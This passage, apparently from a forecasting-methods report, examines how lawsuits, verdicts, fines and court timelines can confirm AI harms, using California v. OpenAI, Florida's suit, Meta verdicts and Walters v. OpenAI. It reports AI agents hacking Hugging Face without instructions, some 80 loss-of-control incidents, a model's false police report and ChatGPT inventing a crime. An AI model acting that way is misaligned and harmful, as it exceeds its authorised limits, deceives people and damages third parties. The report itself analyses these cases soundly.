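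If the figure of 80 is right, it's the most valuable thing forecasters have learned from the case so far, and it came from an investigation, before any judge had ruled. But the number is from the state's summary of what OpenAI said, and "lost control" could cover anything from a serious attack to an agent that briefly visited the wrong website. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*.

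*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that California seemed to be singling it out over a problem that all the big AI labs had found. OpenAI's spokesperson also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. In these statements, OpenAI did not deny that the agents did what the state describes.

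The state is asking for:

- a court order to stop the practices and abate the nuisance, which means removing the danger;
- a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC;
- the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly;
- the surrender of any profits from the violations.

Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state also wants damages, but neither the complaint's title nor Xinhua's list of remedies includes them. This matters because a court usually has to work out what somebody lost before it awards damages, and that finding would have helped a forecaster estimate the size of the harm.

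### What each ending would establish

An early dismissal would probably be based on a point of law, such as whether a badly supervised software test can be a public nuisance. At that stage, California judges assume the facts in the complaint are true and decide whether they would amount to a valid claim, so a dismissal would not be evidence that the intrusion didn't happen.

A settlement would show only that both sides preferred its terms to the risk of a trial. OpenAI, for example, could pay a large sum and accept outside monitoring while still denying every allegation. But if the settlement included an agreed statement of facts, a forecaster could treat it much like an admission.

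Injunctions are harder to interpret because there are several kinds. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction early in a case, after considering who will probably win and which side would suffer more in the meantime, but the trial may go the other way. A permanent injunction normally follows a decision that the defendant broke the law. The parties can also agree to an injunction as part of a settlement, in which case the judge may have decided nothing about the facts. A headline such as "Court orders OpenAI to change its testing" would be accurate for all three.

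A penalty would show that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, but its size would be poor evidence of how much harm occurred, because the law doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If a judge treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half of what SB 53 allows for one violation. If the judge instead counted a million Californians who had seen a misleading statement about safety, the total would be $5 billion, even though the agents had done the same damage.

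Surrendered profits have a similar problem because they measure OpenAI's gain rather than anyone's loss. An order to give up $600 million would exceed SB 1047's $500 million damage threshold, but it could follow from an intrusion whose damage Hugging Face repaired in a few weeks.

A judgment after a full trial would be much better evidence. In 2020 the California Supreme Court held that judges, not juries, decide government suits under the Unfair Competition Law, and either side can ask the judge for a written statement of reasons. That statement might describe which systems the agents entered, what OpenAI knew beforehand and which of its assurances were misleading. It might well leave out how much damage the agents did, because the Attorney General doesn't need to show that anyone lost money or property, as private plaintiffs suing under this law must. The nuisance claim, too, is largely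 about danger to the public, such as the risk to power grids and hospitals.

OpenAI could also win at trial, for instance if the judge decides that its public statements were too vague to mislead anyone, but its agents would still have hacked Hugging Face. A forecaster who used the judgment to answer "did an AI system attack a company on its own?" would conclude No, even though OpenAI itself said in July 2026 that one had.

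### Whether this is enforcement of an AI safety law

California v. OpenAI is an AI safety case in the ordinary sense, but it does not appear to be an enforcement action under an AI safety law such as SB 53. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, not SB 53, and the remedies Xinhua lists don't include SB 53's penalty.

The case could still involve SB 53 indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, so the state can often base a claim on a breach of another law. Bonta accuses OpenAI of not complying with its own internal policies. If one of those policies were part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow, a judge could find a breach of SB 53 and impose the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law. Forecasters would then have reason to disagree about whether this was enforcement "under" an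 AI safety law.

Small differences in wording already give different answers:

| Question | Answer on December 5, 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has a US state brought an enforcement action under an AI safety law? | Probably No | California's suit cites general laws in its caption, though an argument based on SB 53 could make the answer disputable |
| Has a US state sued an AI developer over what its agents did on their own? | Yes | California did so on November 16 |
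| Has a developer paid a penalty under SB 53? | Apparently No | No such penalty has become public |
| Has a court found that AI agents hacked a company without instructions? | Apparently No | OpenAI has said that its agents did so, but that is not a court finding |

A lawsuit over the Midas Project's February 2026 allegation about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex would fit the first question better. Much of the dispute is about a few words, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI says the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. But OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on proxy tests. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI therefore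 can't be sure.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, no case has become public. The office may have concluded that OpenAI had complied, may still be investigating, or may have had more urgent things to do. Outsiders can't tell which, so the lack of a lawsuit doesn't show that the office decided in OpenAI's favour.

### Florida v. OpenAI

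Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, over harms from its chatbot, ChatGPT. According to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses the company of concealing serious risks, ignoring safety warnings and marketing a dangerous product to children. The state is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Florida prosecutors have also opened a criminal investigation after reading chat logs between ChatGPT and the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people.

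Florida's suit against OpenAI has ten counts and asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). The counts include deceptive trade practices, public nuisance, and two ordinary injury claims, negligence and strict liability. To win on negligence, Florida would normally have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness harmed somebody, but it could win on deceptive practices by showing that the company misled consumers. A Florida judgment could therefore be stronger evidence of harm than a California one, but only if the state won on a count that requires proof of harm, so a forecaster would have to check the verdict on each count.

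The two sides in Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman have so far mostly fought over which court should hear it. By July, the case had moved from state court to federal judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*), and Florida was asking for it to be sent back. In September, a judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), more than three months after Florida had filed its complaint.

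On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would bar OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. The request cites the summer's hacks, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

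The request combines a complaint about minors with a separate one about rogue AI agents. If the judge granted only the part about minors, journalists could truthfully report that Florida had won an injunction in a case about rogue AI agents, even if the judge had not considered the agents.

### New Mexico v. Meta

None of the state cases against OpenAI seems to have reached a verdict. The closest case with a verdict is the suit New Mexico's Attorney General filed against Meta in December 2023 over child safety on its social media platforms. On March 24, 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, and the penalties came to $375 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*.

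The case shows that an attorney general can get evidence that outsiders can't. Stanford Law School writes that jurors saw internal Meta documents, including employee warnings that the company had disregarded, and the results of the state's own undercover-style investigation, Operation MetaPhile. Meta had argued that federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but the court let the state's consumer-protection claims go ahead, which made discovery possible. A day after the verdict, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a young user's injury case.

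New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the $375 million total implies at least 75,000 violations. It isn't an estimate of the harm to the state's children. A company that made one terrible decision affecting ten children could owe far less than one that repeated a mildly misleading claim to a hundred thousand people. The same would be true of penalties against OpenAI under California's law.

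The verdict could also produce a false positive. Meta develops advanced AI models, so a question on whether "a court will penalise an AI company more than $100 million for endangering people" could have resolved Yes in March 2026, even though the case was about social media and gave no evidence about the risks of those models. Question writers can prevent this by requiring that an AI model's output or actions caused the harm, and by defining "AI model", since recommendation algorithms are AI too.

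### Fining decisions by the European Commission

In the United States, an attorney general who wants a penalty under laws like these has to persuade a court. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can impose a fine itself. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have used this power yet.

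Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. EU law also requires the Commission to give reasons for its decisions. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. For a forecaster, a reasoned decision would be more useful than a jury verdict, because it should explain what the company did and which evidence the Commission relied on. It might also arrive sooner, since it doesn't require a trial first.

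The weakness is that the Commission acts as both investigator and judge. No independent court has tested its findings when it publishes them.

As with the American laws, whether a fine is evidence of harm depends on the reason for it. The Commission can fine a company for withholding documents or refusing access to a model, but such a fine wouldn't show that the model had hurt anyone. A fine for failing to report a serious incident would be better evidence. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But it has no numerical threshold, so a single death could be enough.

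Companies can also avoid a finding by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding while declaring that it has no further grounds for action. Some European investigations will therefore probably end without a reasoned fine, just as some American lawsuits end without a verdict.

### How discretion and politics affect which harms reach court

Attorneys general can choose whom to sue, for what and when, and they rarely have to explain why they didn't sue. This freedom, called prosecutorial discretion, is especially important under SB 53 because nobody else can seek the penalty. A count of enforcement actions therefore reflects the priorities of a few officials as well as the number of harms.

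OpenAI's claim that California singled it out has some merit. A few days before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups drafted a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for the same San Francisco court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes among its incidents a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. Bonta may have had good reasons to start with OpenAI, whose agents had attacked another company for days. But using the number of state lawsuits to measure loss of control would suggest that only OpenAI had a problem.

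The nonprofits' suit can only partly fill the gap. Unlike the state, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property themselves, and a judge who decides they did not could dismiss the case without considering what any model did.

A company's cooperation may also affect whether it ends up in court. In September 2025, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, Bonta met Altman and felt "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI later made an agreement with Bonta's office as part of its conversion into a for-profit company. By November 2026 he was accusing it of stonewalling, and he sued. This is only one company and one official, but prosecutors tend to be more lenient with people who cooperate. If that holds here, a developer that responds well to a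 serious incident could stay out of court, while one that handles a smaller incident badly could have a judgment entered against it.

Most state attorneys general are elected, so they have reason to pick cases that voters care about. The first state action against an AI chatbot was Kentucky's 2026 suit against Character Technologies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). When California sued OpenAI over ChatGPT later that year, at least eight states were already doing so, Boone reports. The suits against OpenAI are largely about harm to children, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide and violence. These harms are easy to explain, and each state can find victims among its own residents. A model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk has no such victims, though forecasters may find it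 more alarming.

Party politics seems to explain less about these actions, since the attorneys general who have pursued OpenAI include Republicans in Florida and Alabama and a Democrat, Rob Bonta, in California.

Politics also affects which legal claims exist. In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom to oppose SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. This is partly why the state is now pursuing the Hugging Face attack as an unfair business practice.

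Discretion over whether to sue should matter less after a disaster that kills thousands of people, because nearly every attorney general would be under pressure to act. They might still have nobody worth suing. The developer could be bankrupt or based in a country that ignores American judgments, or an unknown person could have downloaded and modified the model. The state might also have been running the system itself, in which case the attorney general deciding whether to sue would normally also be responsible for defending the state in court.

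## What a verdict or judicial finding establishes about a harm

Even if a case over an AI disaster reaches a verdict, a forecaster has to work out what the court decided. Judges and juries answer only the questions they need to settle a claim between the parties, and those rarely include whether an AI model caused more than 50 deaths.

No AI case is a good example yet. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, searched federal dockets and attorneys general's websites up to October 25, 2026, and found no ruling that held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The closest substitute is K.G.M. v. Meta, the Los Angeles case in which a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. The plaintiff, K.G.M., is a 20-year-old woman whom news reports call Kaley. The jury's verdict forms are public, so anyone can check exactly what it decided.

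### How sure the court has to be

A civil plaintiff only has to show that each part of the claim is more likely than not. A prediction market that resolves Yes on a civil verdict may therefore do so when a careful forecaster, looking at the same evidence, would put the chance that the harm occurred at 60%.

Some issues require stronger proof. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, jurors found by "clear and convincing evidence" that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. This standard lies between the ordinary civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it applied only to the companies' conduct. Jurors had to find only that their apps had more likely than not harmed K.G.M. The jurors didn't have to be unanimous. Ten of the twelve sided with her on every question, according to Good Morning America, and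 California requires only nine.

When courts apply this standard to one victim at a time, their verdicts can add up to a badly wrong total. Suppose 200 patients die after a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose of a drug, and for each patient there is a 40% chance that the dose was the cause. Every family should lose, although the system probably caused about 80 deaths. If instead 60 patients die and the chance is 60% for each, every family should win, although the system probably caused about 36 deaths. A forecaster who counted verdicts would get zero deaths in the first example and 60 in the second, and would be wrong both times about whether the system caused at least 50 deaths.

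### What it means to cause a harm

Lawyers divide causation into two parts. Factual causation usually depends on whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Legal causation, also called proximate cause, depends on whether the connection is close enough to hold the defendant responsible. A judge may consider whether the harm was foreseeable and whether somebody else's deliberate act came between the conduct and the harm.

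A claim can fail on legal causation even if the facts are clear. Suppose a terrorist kills 300 people with a weapon he could not have built without an AI model's instructions. A court might decide that his crime broke the chain of legal responsibility and rule for the developer. Most forecasters would still say the model helped cause the deaths.

The legal test for causation can also be looser than a forecaster's. Many courts accept proof that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in a harm with several causes. Meta argued that Kaley's troubles had other causes, often pointing to her turbulent home life. According to PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, her lawyers only had to show that social media was a substantial factor in the harm. A similar finding about an AI model would not settle Manifold's question based on Nicholas Carlini's,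 which requires the AI system to be the primary cause.

The jury put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube. These percentages divide responsibility between the two defendants and don't show that Meta caused 70% of Kaley's problems. The form had lines for only those two companies, with none for other factors such as her home life, and the numbers had to add up to 100%.

### General verdicts, special verdicts and written findings

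A jury that returns a general verdict announces who won and how much they get, but doesn't give reasons. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Federal Special Verdicts*, a law review article, quotes a description of such verdicts as "inscrutable and essentially mysterious".

In a special verdict, the jury answers written questions, making a written finding on each issue of fact under Rule 49 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. Judges can also ask for a general verdict along with answers to particular questions. If those answers contradict both each other and the verdict, the judge may not enter judgment under Rule 49 and must either have the jury reconsider or order a new trial.

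The jury in K.G.M.'s case answered Yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026). Two of the questions concern harm, specifically whether Meta's negligence or failure to warn was a substantial factor in "causing harm to K.G.M." The jurors did not have to specify what the harm was, which feature of Instagram had caused it, or whether anyone else had suffered. If a jury gave the same answers about an AI developer, the verdict would establish that the developer's carelessness had harmed one person.

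The jury's answers can also leave an issue undecided. Under the version of Rule 49 that the U.S. Court of International Trade uses, if the parties don't ask for a jury decision on an issue and the judge doesn't decide it either, the court is "considered to have made a finding consistent with its judgment". A finding can therefore exist in law even though no judge or juror decided the issue.

Written findings by a judge who tries a case without a jury are the most useful to a forecaster. The judge can describe what the model did, explain which experts were more convincing and say how many people died. But judges have little reason to determine an exact number when it doesn't affect the outcome, and they may write only "dozens of people".

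Criminal cases can produce a death count more directly, because prosecutors can charge each death separately. After the 2018 Camp Fire in California, the utility company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Although there was no finding after trial, the case shows that the number of deaths in a court record can exceed 50.

| Outcome | Could it confirm that an AI model caused more than 50 deaths? |
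|---|---|
| General verdict for one family | No |
| Verdicts for more than 50 families | Yes, by adding them up, if each family had to prove that the model caused the death |
| Special verdict | Only if the questions covered enough deaths |
| Judge's written findings | Yes, if the judge decided the number |
| Convictions for more than 50 killings | Yes, if the model's role was part of what prosecutors had to prove |

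### Why courts rarely count the total

Most damages cases rule on one person's injury. The jury in K.G.M.'s case set only "K.G.M.'s damages", at $3 million (Schulze and Leib, 2026). It would take 334 awards of that size to reach $1 billion, and no court would be responsible for adding them up.

Courts group similar lawsuits, so thousands of plaintiffs can share one judge and one round of discovery, but each still has to prove their own injury. In a class action, one judgment can cover the whole class, but federal judges rarely allow class actions for personal injuries because the cause may differ from person to person.

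The problem is worst when a harm is spread thinly over a large population. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cheated on US emissions tests, so the cars polluted more on the road than the law allowed. *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health* (Barrett, Speth and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the extra pollution from 2008 to 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 150. According to MIT News, the estimate was based on how the pollution would spread and how much it would raise the risk of death for the people who breathed it. This method doesn't identify who died, so a widow could hardly prove that Volkswagen's exhaust, among all the other pollution in the air, had probably killed her husband.

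Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*: conspiracy to defraud the government and customers and to violate the Clean Air Act, obstruction of justice, and importing goods with false statements. None of these crimes required proof that anyone had died. If forecasters had asked in 2008 whether a court would find that cheating software in cars had killed more than 50 Americans, the guilty plea would not have resolved the question as Yes, even though the best estimate of deaths was above 50.

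If all the victims die in one event, aggregation is much less of a problem. Suppose an AI agent causes an explosion at a chemical plant that kills 70 people. A single family's case could establish what caused the explosion, and the coroner's records would show how many people died. But a question that required the court itself to find more than 50 deaths would still resolve No.

### What the money measures

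Compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the plaintiff's loss, come closest to measuring harm. But damages for a death often depend on what the victim would have earned, so an accident that kills ten surgeons can cost the defendant far more than one that kills ten pensioners. Some states also cap damages for pain and suffering.

Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter. The jury in K.G.M.'s case added $3 million for this purpose, so the $6 million total is twice what it thought she had lost. California juries also consider the defendant's wealth when setting punitive damages, so the same injury could cost Google much more than a start-up.

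The size of a penalty may be even less related to the size of the harm. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Barrett and colleagues estimated the social cost of the early deaths at about $450 million. The penalties were more than eight times SB 1047's $500 million threshold, while the estimated health damage was just below it.

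### How a defendant can win although the harm is real

Several legal defences can succeed even if everyone agrees the plaintiff was hurt. Many of them came up in Garcia v. Character Technologies, which a mother brought against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son's death. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead.

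- **No legal duty.** Negligence requires a duty of care towards the victim. A judge might decide that a company that publishes a model's weights owes no such duty to strangers who are injured by someone else's modified copy.
- **Immunity for hosted content.** Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on how the apps were designed. Chatbots write their own text, and Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected this defence for them.
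- **Free speech.** The defendants in Garcia argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, as opposed to ideas or expressions in it.
- **Lack of jurisdiction.** A court can't rule against a defendant that has too little connection with its state. Conway allowed Character's founders to raise this objection again after discovery.
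- **Time limits.** California generally gives people two years to sue over a personal injury. The clock may start later if they couldn't have known the cause, but some victims will still be too late.

The parties in Garcia settled, so no court decided whether the app had caused the boy's death or whether its output was protected speech. Moen reports that Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, so it can also leave a real harm without a finding.

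### Walters v. OpenAI

The most thorough American ruling on whether a chatbot defamed somebody illustrates how several defences can combine. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT summarised the complaint accurately when he pasted in text from it. When he gave it a link instead, it first replied that it couldn't open the document, but after he kept trying, it made up an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the group. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that this was false, and Walters sued OpenAI.

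In January 2024 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, refused to dismiss the case. Her order gave no detailed explanation, as is common in state courts, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. On May 19, 2025, after discovery, she granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes in detail:

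| Ground | What the judge decided | Was it about harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Defamatory meaning | A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact | Partly, since Riehl didn't believe it and so didn't think worse of Walters |
| Fault | Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, let alone that it knew the statement was false or likely to be | No |
| Damages | Walters had admitted under oath that the output did him no damage | Yes, except that he was also refused punitive damages for not asking OpenAI for a correction |

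Each ground was enough on its own. If Riehl had believed ChatGPT and published the story, and Walters had lost his radio show, the rulings on meaning and damages would probably have been different, but OpenAI could still have won on fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot that the company knew would make things up. Cason rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful the company had been. A forecaster who knew only that OpenAI had won therefore couldn't tell whether, or how badly, Walters had been harmed.

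Yet the ruling does support the claim that ChatGPT invented a crime and attributed it to a real person. A forecasting question about whether a chatbot had done this could reasonably resolve Yes based on the case, even though the developer won.

The ruling doesn't show how other cases would go because, as the law firm Haynes Boone points out, it is one trial court's view on facts that are unlikely to recur. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, makes a more substantial claim in its suit against Google. It alleges that customers left after an AI search summary falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company.

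A defamation win would establish different things in different countries. In some American cases, the law presumes damage if the statement accused the plaintiff of a crime. In England, a claimant has to show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. An English win would therefore be better evidence of harm, though a claimant could win by showing that harm was likely even if it never happened. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks Walters would have struggled with the English test too.

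### Default judgments, reversals and conflicting verdicts

If a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment against it. American courts then generally treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as admitted, apart from the amount of damages. This could easily lead to a false finding of AI harm. An anonymous developer or a foreign company with no American assets might ignore a suit that blamed its model for 60 deaths, and the plaintiffs could win without anyone challenging their evidence.

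Even when a judge reviews evidence before entering a default judgment, that evidence comes from only one side. In 2011 a federal judge in New York found that Iran, which had not appeared in court, had supported the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission had reported in 2004 that it found no evidence that Iran knew the attacks were being planned.

A verdict after a full trial may also be overturned. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge in K.G.M.'s case refused in June 2026 to overturn the jury's decision, and the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July. If Meta wins, the effect on the evidence of harm will depend on the court's reason. An appeals court might decide that there wasn't enough evidence of causation, as a Texas court did with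 a verdict over the painkiller Vioxx. It might instead decide that Section 230 should have blocked the case, which would leave the evidence that Instagram harmed K.G.M. as strong as before.

Juries can also disagree about the same product because they hear different plaintiffs, experts and lawyers. One jury may blame a chatbot for a suicide while another, in a similar case, does not. Both can be right, because the chatbot may have caused only one of the deaths. But if they disagree about something common to both cases, such as whether the chatbot was defective, at least one is wrong, and the courts may never settle which.

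### When one finding binds later cases

A rule called issue preclusion limits such conflicts. A party that has lost on an issue in one case usually can't argue it again in another. The rule applies only if the issue is the same, the parties actually contested it, the court decided it in a final judgment, and the judgment depended on it. The party must also have had a fair chance to make its case.

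The rule works mainly against defendants. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the US Supreme Court allowed new plaintiffs to rely on a finding against a company that had lost an earlier case. But if an AI developer wins against one family, the next family can still sue and isn't bound by the earlier finding, because that family had no chance to argue its case. The Court also warned that holding a company to one loss may be unfair if it has won other cases on the same issue.

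Suppose a court finds that an AI system sent the command that made a chemical plant explode. Seventy families might be able to rely on that finding, so that each has to prove only its own loss. This is about as close as ordinary injury law comes to solving the aggregation problem. Such a finding would help much less in cases about chatbots and suicide, where every family has to prove what the chatbot did to one particular person.

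A finding from one case can be hard to reuse in another. In K.G.M., the jury decided that Meta was negligent in the "design or operation" of Instagram, but another court couldn't tell from the verdict which feature the jury meant. In California the judgment also has no binding effect on other cases while the appeal is pending. The judgment in Walters had other grounds independent of the finding, and courts disagree about whether a finding in such a judgment binds anyone.

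Forecasters can use these conditions even if no second lawsuit is planned. A finding that the parties contested, and that the judgment depended on, is much better evidence than a default judgment or a court's passing remark.

### Courts, accident investigators and scientists

The case for relying on courts to find facts rests largely on each side testing the other's evidence, which works only if both sides do it. Cason accepted that OpenAI led the industry in reducing false output because OpenAI's expert testified to it and Walters did not rebut the testimony. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, advises future plaintiffs to rebut the experts. A forecaster shouldn't treat Cason's finding as an independent comparison of AI companies.

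Jurors aren't scientists, and Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts keep rejecting the premise behind the verdicts against Meta and YouTube. Techdirt isn't neutral, since it also opposes the verdicts out of fear for the open internet. The verdicts and the research also conflict less than they seem to. Studies could find that social media does little harm on average even if it badly hurt one young woman, K.G.M., and her jury had to decide only about her.

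Scientists are better than courts at estimating totals, but they often can't say whether a threshold has been passed. The Volkswagen study's interval of 10 to 150 deaths, for example, doesn't settle whether more than 50 people died. *Public health impact and economic costs of Volkswagen's lack of compliance* (2016) estimated 5 to 50 premature deaths for each year of extra emissions. A court facing the same uncertainty would have to rule for one side, which would make its answer clearer but no more accurate. The range is more useful to a forecaster who wants to know how many people died.

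For a single disaster, an official accident investigation is probably the best source. Investigators examine the whole event, including all the deaths, and don't need to decide who should pay. Indonesia's investigators concluded in 2019 that flight-control software had contributed to the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX that killed 189 people. The US criminal case against Boeing, by contrast, was about deceiving regulators. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, so a jury may reach a different conclusion without having read them.

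Investigators often depend on the manufacturer for technical knowledge, and nobody cross-examines them before they publish. The bigger problem is that the United States doesn't appear to have an equivalent board for AI, so outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face intrusion on terms agreed with OpenAI. Unless a government gives somebody the power to investigate AI disasters without the developer's permission, a lawsuit may be the only way to get the evidence, even if the court never determines how many people died.

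## How long it takes to get from a harm to a judgment

A lawsuit won't help a forecaster if it ends after the question has closed, even if it brings out all the evidence. The resolution lag is the time between a harm and the event that officially confirms it. In the sample question about critical harm, that event is a court's finding, so if a harm occurs at the end of the fourth year, the court has only one year to reach its finding.

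### The parts of the lag

Before anybody can sue, somebody has to discover the harm, attribute it to an AI system and investigate it well enough to write a complaint. No agency seems to publish figures on how long this takes, but it varies a lot. California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Volkswagen sold cars with software to cheat emissions tests from 2008, and US regulators didn't publicly accuse it until 2015.

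An AI harm could stay hidden just as long. If a hospital's AI system slightly underestimated the risk of heart attacks in women, the extra deaths would look like ordinary heart attacks until somebody compared thousands of records. Even when the harm is obvious, it can take a long time to identify the AI model involved, since a criminal who used a model to plan an attack has good reason to hide which model it was.

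The official statistics start when the plaintiff files the complaint:

| Part of the lag | Federal courts | California courts |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, attribution, investigation | No figure | No figure |
| Filing to the end of the case, however it ends | Median 6.9 months | 65% of cases within 12 months, 78% within 18, 86% within 24 |
| Pre-trial motions | No separate figure | No separate figure |
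| Filing to trial | Median 33.7 months | No figure |
| Notice of appeal to decision | Median 10.2 months | 90% of civil appeals within 800 days |

The federal trial-court figures come from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* and are for the year to June 2026. The appeal time, also from U.S. Courts, is for the year to September 2025 and covers civil and criminal appeals together. California's figures come from the Judicial Council of California's *2026 Court Statistics Report* and are for the year to June 2025. The state's trial-court figures cover claims above $35,000.

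The official federal median from filing in the lower court to the end of an appeal is 33.6 months. Adding the separate medians for the two stages gives 44 months, but those medians describe different groups of cases. The official figure is probably lower because most appeals are about cases that never had a trial. For a case that does have one, 44 months is likely to be closer.

New Mexico's suit against Meta took 27 months from complaint to verdict. As a rough estimate, California v. OpenAI would reach a judgment in early 2029 if it moved at the same speed. OpenAI could then appeal, and San Francisco's appeal judges decide 90% of civil appeals within about 620 to 830 days, depending on the division. The case could easily last until 2031, even though Hugging Face and OpenAI published the main facts in July 2026.

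Waiting for the appeal can change the answer. California's appeal courts reversed about 18% of the civil judgments they ruled on in the year to June 2025.

### What the medians leave out

The federal median of 6.9 months mostly describes cases that ended without a trial. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5. U.S. District Courts–Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition* covers 355,243 cases for the year to September 2025. Only 1,462 of them (0.4%) ended during a trial, and their median was 30.7 months. In California, juries also tried 0.4% of cases (768 of 198,537), but judges sitting alone tried another 31,803.

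One large group of lawsuits can also distort the median. The federal median from filing to the end of the case was 8.1 months in the year to June 2024, 22.5 months the next year and 6.9 months the year after. The jump came largely from a single federal court, in northern Florida, which was handling the lawsuits over defective earplugs, the largest consolidated docket in history according to CPR's *MDL Cases Soar*. That court closed 148,428 cases in the year to September 2025, more than 40% of the national total, and their median age was 47.7 months. The median time to trial barely changed over the same period, so it's a much better guide for a forecaster.

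These medians cover only cases that have reached the stage being measured. In June 2026, 125,478 federal civil cases, about a quarter of those pending, were more than three years old. Their final length won't appear in the statistics until they end. The California percentages are also incomplete because five county courts, including those of San Diego, Sacramento and Riverside, reported no completed cases of this type.

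The time to trial also excludes the months a judge may need to write a decision afterwards. And a typical civil case, such as a contract dispute or a car accident, is much simpler than a case about whether an AI agent caused an explosion at a chemical plant. So 33.7 months is an optimistic estimate for a contested AI disaster, even before adding the time needed to discover and investigate the harm.

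### How many harms a deadline cuts off

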